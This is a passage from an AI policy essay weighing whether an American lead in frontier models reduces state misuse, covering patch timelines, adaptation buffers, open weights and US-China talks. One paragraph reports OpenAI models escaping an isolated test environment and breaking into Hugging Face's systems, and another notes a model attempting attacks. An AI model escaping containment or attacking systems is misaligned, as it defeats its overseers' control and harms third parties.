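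The example also shows that extending the lead has diminishing value. Once the last critical system is secure, a longer lead gives no further protection against misuse of that capability. Real organisations secure their systems at different speeds, so each additional month would still protect some of the slower ones. A large software company may issue a fix within days, while a hospital may have to wait for the supplier of an old machine to provide one.

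The lag in the formula should be the time a follower takes to match the particular dangerous skill. For Mythos Preview's ability to write exploits, that lag was slightly less than five months, from Anthropic's announcement to the release of GLM-5.3's weights. Companies that had Mythos Preview from the first day and needed five months to make repairs would have finished about a week and a half after that release.

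Most organisations had no such access. They could use weaker public models such as GPT-5.5 or, from June, Claude Fable 5, whose filters block some harmless security work. Open-weight models may still trail Mythos Preview in long attacks on whole networks, since no public test has shown one matching it.

The formula suits hacking better than other kinds of misuse. Preparing for a new biological weapon could require vaccines, laboratories and trained staff, which take years to build up, so a lead of several months would allow time for only a small part of the work. Surveillance is even harder to prepare for. A lead may delay police surveillance of a religious minority's messages, for example, and encryption can help protect them, but members of the minority can do little else with the extra time.

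### What defenders did with Mythos Preview

The critical flaws that Anthropic says Mythos Preview found are good evidence that early access helps defenders find flaws. They are weaker evidence for the fourth premise, which also requires defenders to fix the flaws.

To repair a flaw, someone has to confirm that it is real, write a fix, check that the fix breaks nothing else and distribute it. Millions of users and organisations then have to install it. The roughly 40 technology firms with early access could do everything for their customers except install the fix. Publishing a fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new versions of a program to find the flaw. The defenders' early access can therefore increase the danger for a while to anyone who is slow to install updates.

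The best measure of success would be the share of exposed machines that had been patched by the time GLM-5.3's weights came out. The number of firms with access and the number of flaws they found don't measure this. Woodward and Rogoyski think the immediate problem may be that frontier models find flaws faster than organisations can fix them. If so, giving more defenders the best model would mainly add to the list of known flaws, unless the model also wrote and tested the fixes.

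Attackers have been improving quickly. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a March 2026 report by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which found that in 18 months the best public models had gone from making almost no progress on a simulated attack on a company to completing more than half of it. A full attempt cost about £65. The centre also found that the models' attacks tended to be fairly easy to detect.

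Most successful break-ins still exploit basic weaknesses, such as default passwords and outdated software. That makes the fourth premise easier to satisfy, but organisations have put off fixing these weaknesses for years, and it is unclear why a few more months would persuade them to act. Basic security may also no longer be enough against the best models, because GPT-6 Astra has since taken over a hardened test network.

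### Adaptation buffers

Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, has proposed a similar idea for AI misuse in general. She calls the time between the first demonstration of a capability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer", and says society should use it to become more resilient (The Cognitive Revolution, *Helen Toner*).

Toner's *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* presents buffers as more realistic and less authoritarian than trying to keep dangerous AI out of the wrong hands permanently. The falling cost of training supports her view, because a government would have to monitor more and more people and computers to keep a capability scarce.

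Bessent regards the lead as the defence against misuse, while Toner regards it as a limited period in which to build one. Both can favour measures that lengthen the delay, but only in Toner's view does the value of those measures depend on what is done in that period.

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given AI capability at a given level of diffusion. The paper recommends adaptation alongside controls on development, which Bernardi and colleagues expect to become less practical as the number of developers grows. Unlike adaptations such as better hospital security, controls also block useful applications.

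A government could still spend years lengthening the delay that a lead provides, yet do little to build defences in that time. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* calls nonproliferation brittle because it depends on a single chokepoint, whereas resilience spreads defences across society. But resilience requires ordinary, competent policymaking by many agencies, and politicians find it easier to justify intervening in a few AI companies than in society at large.

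### Whether followers will keep publishing

The fifth premise describes Chinese practice in 2026 fairly well. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 even though the model's safeguards had not stopped it from attempting attacks. The premise could become less accurate, because Alibaba now keeps its best model closed, Tencent has reduced the hacking functions of its Hy4 model, and Beijing is considering export restrictions on AI for cyberattacks. Washington and Beijing also share an interest in restricting access. In May 2026 Bessent announced plans for a joint protocol "to make sure non-state actors don't get a hold of these models", according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*.

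Foreign states can obtain a dangerous model if even one developer releases it openly. Suppose five Chinese developers can each build such a model and each has an 80% chance of keeping it closed. If they decide independently, the chance that all five models stay closed is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. A binding rule from Beijing would change this calculation because the developers' decisions would no longer be independent.

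If Chinese developers stopped publishing their best models, China's willingness to share them would matter more to Iran and North Korea than the length of the American lead. The fifth premise is largely irrelevant to the risk of misuse by the Chinese government itself.

### A longer lead can mean two things

Even if all five premises were true, the conclusion would depend on how the lead grew. The United States can lengthen the lead by slowing the followers or by speeding up its own companies. In a hypothetical case, an American model reaches a dangerous capability in January, and a follower publishes a model with the same capability in July.

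| Change | American model | Follower's release | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | January | July | 6 months |
| The follower slows by three months | January | October | 9 months |
| The leader speeds up by three months | October of the previous year | July | 9 months |
| The leader slows by three months | April | July | 3 months |

Slowing the follower keeps the capability away from hostile states until October. Speeding up the leader gives defenders the same nine months, but the states still get the capability in July, or possibly earlier if the follower learns from the leader's model. The American model is also exposed to theft three months sooner.

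The last row shows that a shorter lead does not necessarily give hostile states the capability sooner. If the lead shrinks because the American developer slows down, those states get the capability at the same time as before, but defenders have less time to work with the American version first. Chip controls and better security can therefore reduce the risk in ways that faster American development cannot.

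### How far democracies can slow down

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) calls on AI companies to improve their models more slowly so that work on preventing risks can keep up. His reasons include misuse and the danger of losing control of AI. He wants to keep the lead over autocracies "as large as possible" because its size limits how much democracies can slow down. If they slow by more than the lead, he warns, Chinese projects that have not slowed will pull ahead.

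This limit follows from simple arithmetic. If 1 is the normal pace of progress, the time until the follower catches up is

time = lead ÷ (follower's pace − leader's pace).

With a lead of six months, American companies could stop completely for six months or work at half speed for a year. That assumes the follower keeps its normal pace. A follower that relies on distillation also slows when the leader does. Suppose that a third of its progress comes from new American models:

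| American companies with a six-month lead | Follower's progress is independent | A third of it depends on American models |
|---|---|---|
| Stop completely | 6 months until the follower catches up | 9 months |
| Work at half speed | 12 months | 18 months |

The third is an invented figure. The follower would also have older answers to train on, and if only some American companies slowed down, it could use the others' models. Still, the calculation shows that Amodei's limit is too strict to the extent that Chinese developers depend on American models, and Anthropic itself has argued that this dependence is heavy.

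Amodei's company, Anthropic, has an interest in the outcome. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that it is winning the AI race and preparing to sell shares to the public. A slowdown that applied to everyone would help preserve its position. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* objects that expensive rules would keep out new companies, and says open-source models are perhaps the greatest long-term competitive threat to Anthropic and OpenAI. Measures against Chinese developers would also weaken some of Anthropic's cheapest competitors. Anthropic's interest is a reason to ask for a more precise goal than the largest possible lead, though it doesn't make the arithmetic wrong.

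Qian got no clear answer in Washington when she asked how large a lead would be enough. She infers from American policies that the implicit goal is always "the larger, the better". She thinks the problem is psychological, because people who fear losing to China keep finding new Chinese advantages, such as electricity or surveillance data, and so never feel that a lead is safe. "Get ahead first" can then be used indefinitely as an argument against slowing down.

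Others have noticed the same vagueness. Toner told Wiblin in a podcast interview that there had been little clarity or agreement about what chip export controls were supposed to achieve. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks which capabilities the United States should lead in, by how much and for how long.

The Decoder's *Anthropic frames AI competition with China as a now or never moment* reports that Anthropic's favourable scenario for 2028 includes a lead of 12 to 24 months. That is well above the measured lags, and by the formula it would allow a complete stop of one to two years. Anthropic expects such a lead to come from tighter controls on chips, cloud access and distillation, but it does not promise to slow down once the lead is reached.

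In principle, policymakers could estimate how long a lead needs to be. To protect against misuse, it must last as long as defenders need to get access and repair their systems, which was six months in the example above. For a slowdown, the lead needed depends on how long the planned safety work takes. Both estimates would be rough and would differ between capabilities, but without them policymakers can't tell whether a measured lead is long enough.

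### What racing does to safety

Trying to extend the lead can also make the leaders careless. Amodei acknowledges that commercial pressure can cause a race to the bottom. *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security* (2025) argues that lowering the standards for acceptable AI risk can damage national security. If the United States builds unreliable models into its infrastructure and defence systems, the models may make deadly mistakes, and adversaries can exploit the models' weaknesses.

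Models have improved a lot since then, but the companies' control over them has not always kept up. In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment the company had believed was isolated and broke into Hugging Face's systems. Woodward and Rogoyski blame human failures, because OpenAI had reduced the models' safeguards and not isolated them well enough. The incident shows that a leading company can overestimate how well it has contained its own models, and such mistakes could also help an intruder steal them. It doesn't prove that competition caused the failures.

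A very large lead might also provoke China. Bauschard asks how China would react if the United States gained the overwhelming advantage that Amodei wants. A government that expected to fall permanently behind would have more reason to steal American models, sabotage data centres or act against Taiwan before its position got worse. These are conjectures, but anyone who argues that a lead makes conflict less likely has to address them.

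### Open weights for defenders

Many defenders depend on the same models that are considered a danger in this argument. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to investigate its July break-in, and American allies may need such models if Washington cuts off access to American models again.

The formula for the defenders' margin helps show when openness is useful. If a company publishes the weights of a model with a new and dangerous capability, everyone can start repairs at once, but attackers can start at once too, so the lag and the access delay both fall to zero. If repairs take five months, defenders would be five months short, compared with two months if the lag were four months and the access delay one month.

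Publishing a model's weights gives attackers little if they can already download a model at least as dangerous, but it gives a small water company a tool it can run privately and adapt. At least for hacking, the case for open weights is therefore strong for models behind the frontier and weak for those at it. Staged access could give defenders some of the benefit earlier if companies extended it beyond the largest technology firms.

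### Misuse by the leading state

The argument counts only misuse by hostile states. *AI and Nationalism Are a Deadly Combination* criticises using fear of China to justify building powerful AI for the American government. Amodei himself warns of swarms of autonomous armed drones and of surveillance that lets a dictatorship watch everything its citizens do. Those technologies would be dangerous in any government's hands.

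A larger lead gives the leading state a greater advantage over other countries and perhaps over its own citizens. Supporters of an American lead can reply that American courts, elections and newspapers restrain the government more than their Chinese counterparts do. This is a serious reason to prefer an American lead to a Chinese one, but a weaker reason to want the American lead to be as large as possible, because those institutions would then have to restrain a much more powerful state. Friendly governments can misuse American models too, as in the influence operation that Anthropic attributed to Emirati officials.

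Whether a lead lowers the risk of misuse by states depends partly on whose risk counts. A larger lead could make Americans safer from foreign attacks while making people in other countries more vulnerable to American power. Assumptions about defenders and about how far Chinese developers lag can't settle whose risk should count.

### Agreement with China

An American lead limits the Chinese government's behaviour only while Chinese models remain too weak for its plans. An agreement between the two countries could in principle restrain the government for longer, and it could also influence whether Chinese developers publish dangerous models. But it would be much less likely to end espionage, which both countries practise.

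The two governments agreed to start a dialogue on AI at a summit in Beijing in May 2026. On 20 September Bessent proposed a system for alerting each other to AI incidents. *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the talks left out chip controls and that Beijing had not yet said whether it accepted the proposal. China's commerce ministry counted this round of trade talks as the first dialogue on AI (Global Times, *China, US hold first dialogue on AI*, 2026). Days later the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026).

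Before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, Bessent said the two sides wanted to use the dialogue to prevent misunderstandings, share good practice in testing advanced models, keep human judgement in control and set up a direct channel for reporting serious incidents, according to Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary*.

After the meeting, Bessent announced that the presidents had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions that use AI. This goes further than the 2024 understanding between Xi and Joe Biden, which covered only the decision to fire nuclear weapons. But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* notes that no written statement from the talks included the agreement. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, adds that neither government has explained how the agreement would work. The Chinese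 account is more general. Xi called for closer coordination against AI's safety risks and for keeping AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

By early December there seemed to be no public report of a separate round of the dialogue or of a working incident channel. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* describes promises of more cooperation on AI but no major breakthrough. Even a working channel would mainly help with accidents, since a government that had ordered a cyberattack would be unlikely to use it to report the attack.

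The talks may still be useful. Former officials told Chow (2026, *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests*) that the talks could give Washington insight into China's advances, risks and vulnerabilities. That insight would help in assessing the first premise of the argument for a lead, since the evidence for that premise currently comes from tests of published models.

Measures that extend the lead can make agreement harder. Washington restricted China's access to rented chips three days before the Shenzhen meeting, and China's commerce ministry threatened countermeasures. Amodei's plan has the same difficulty because it seeks both a larger lead over China and eventual international coordination. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the Global Times described the plan as an attempt to curb China's AI development, while Trump rejected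 the slowdown. Bessent maintains that competition will not affect the understanding on military AI. Trump and Xi are due to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December, where they could put that understanding in writing.
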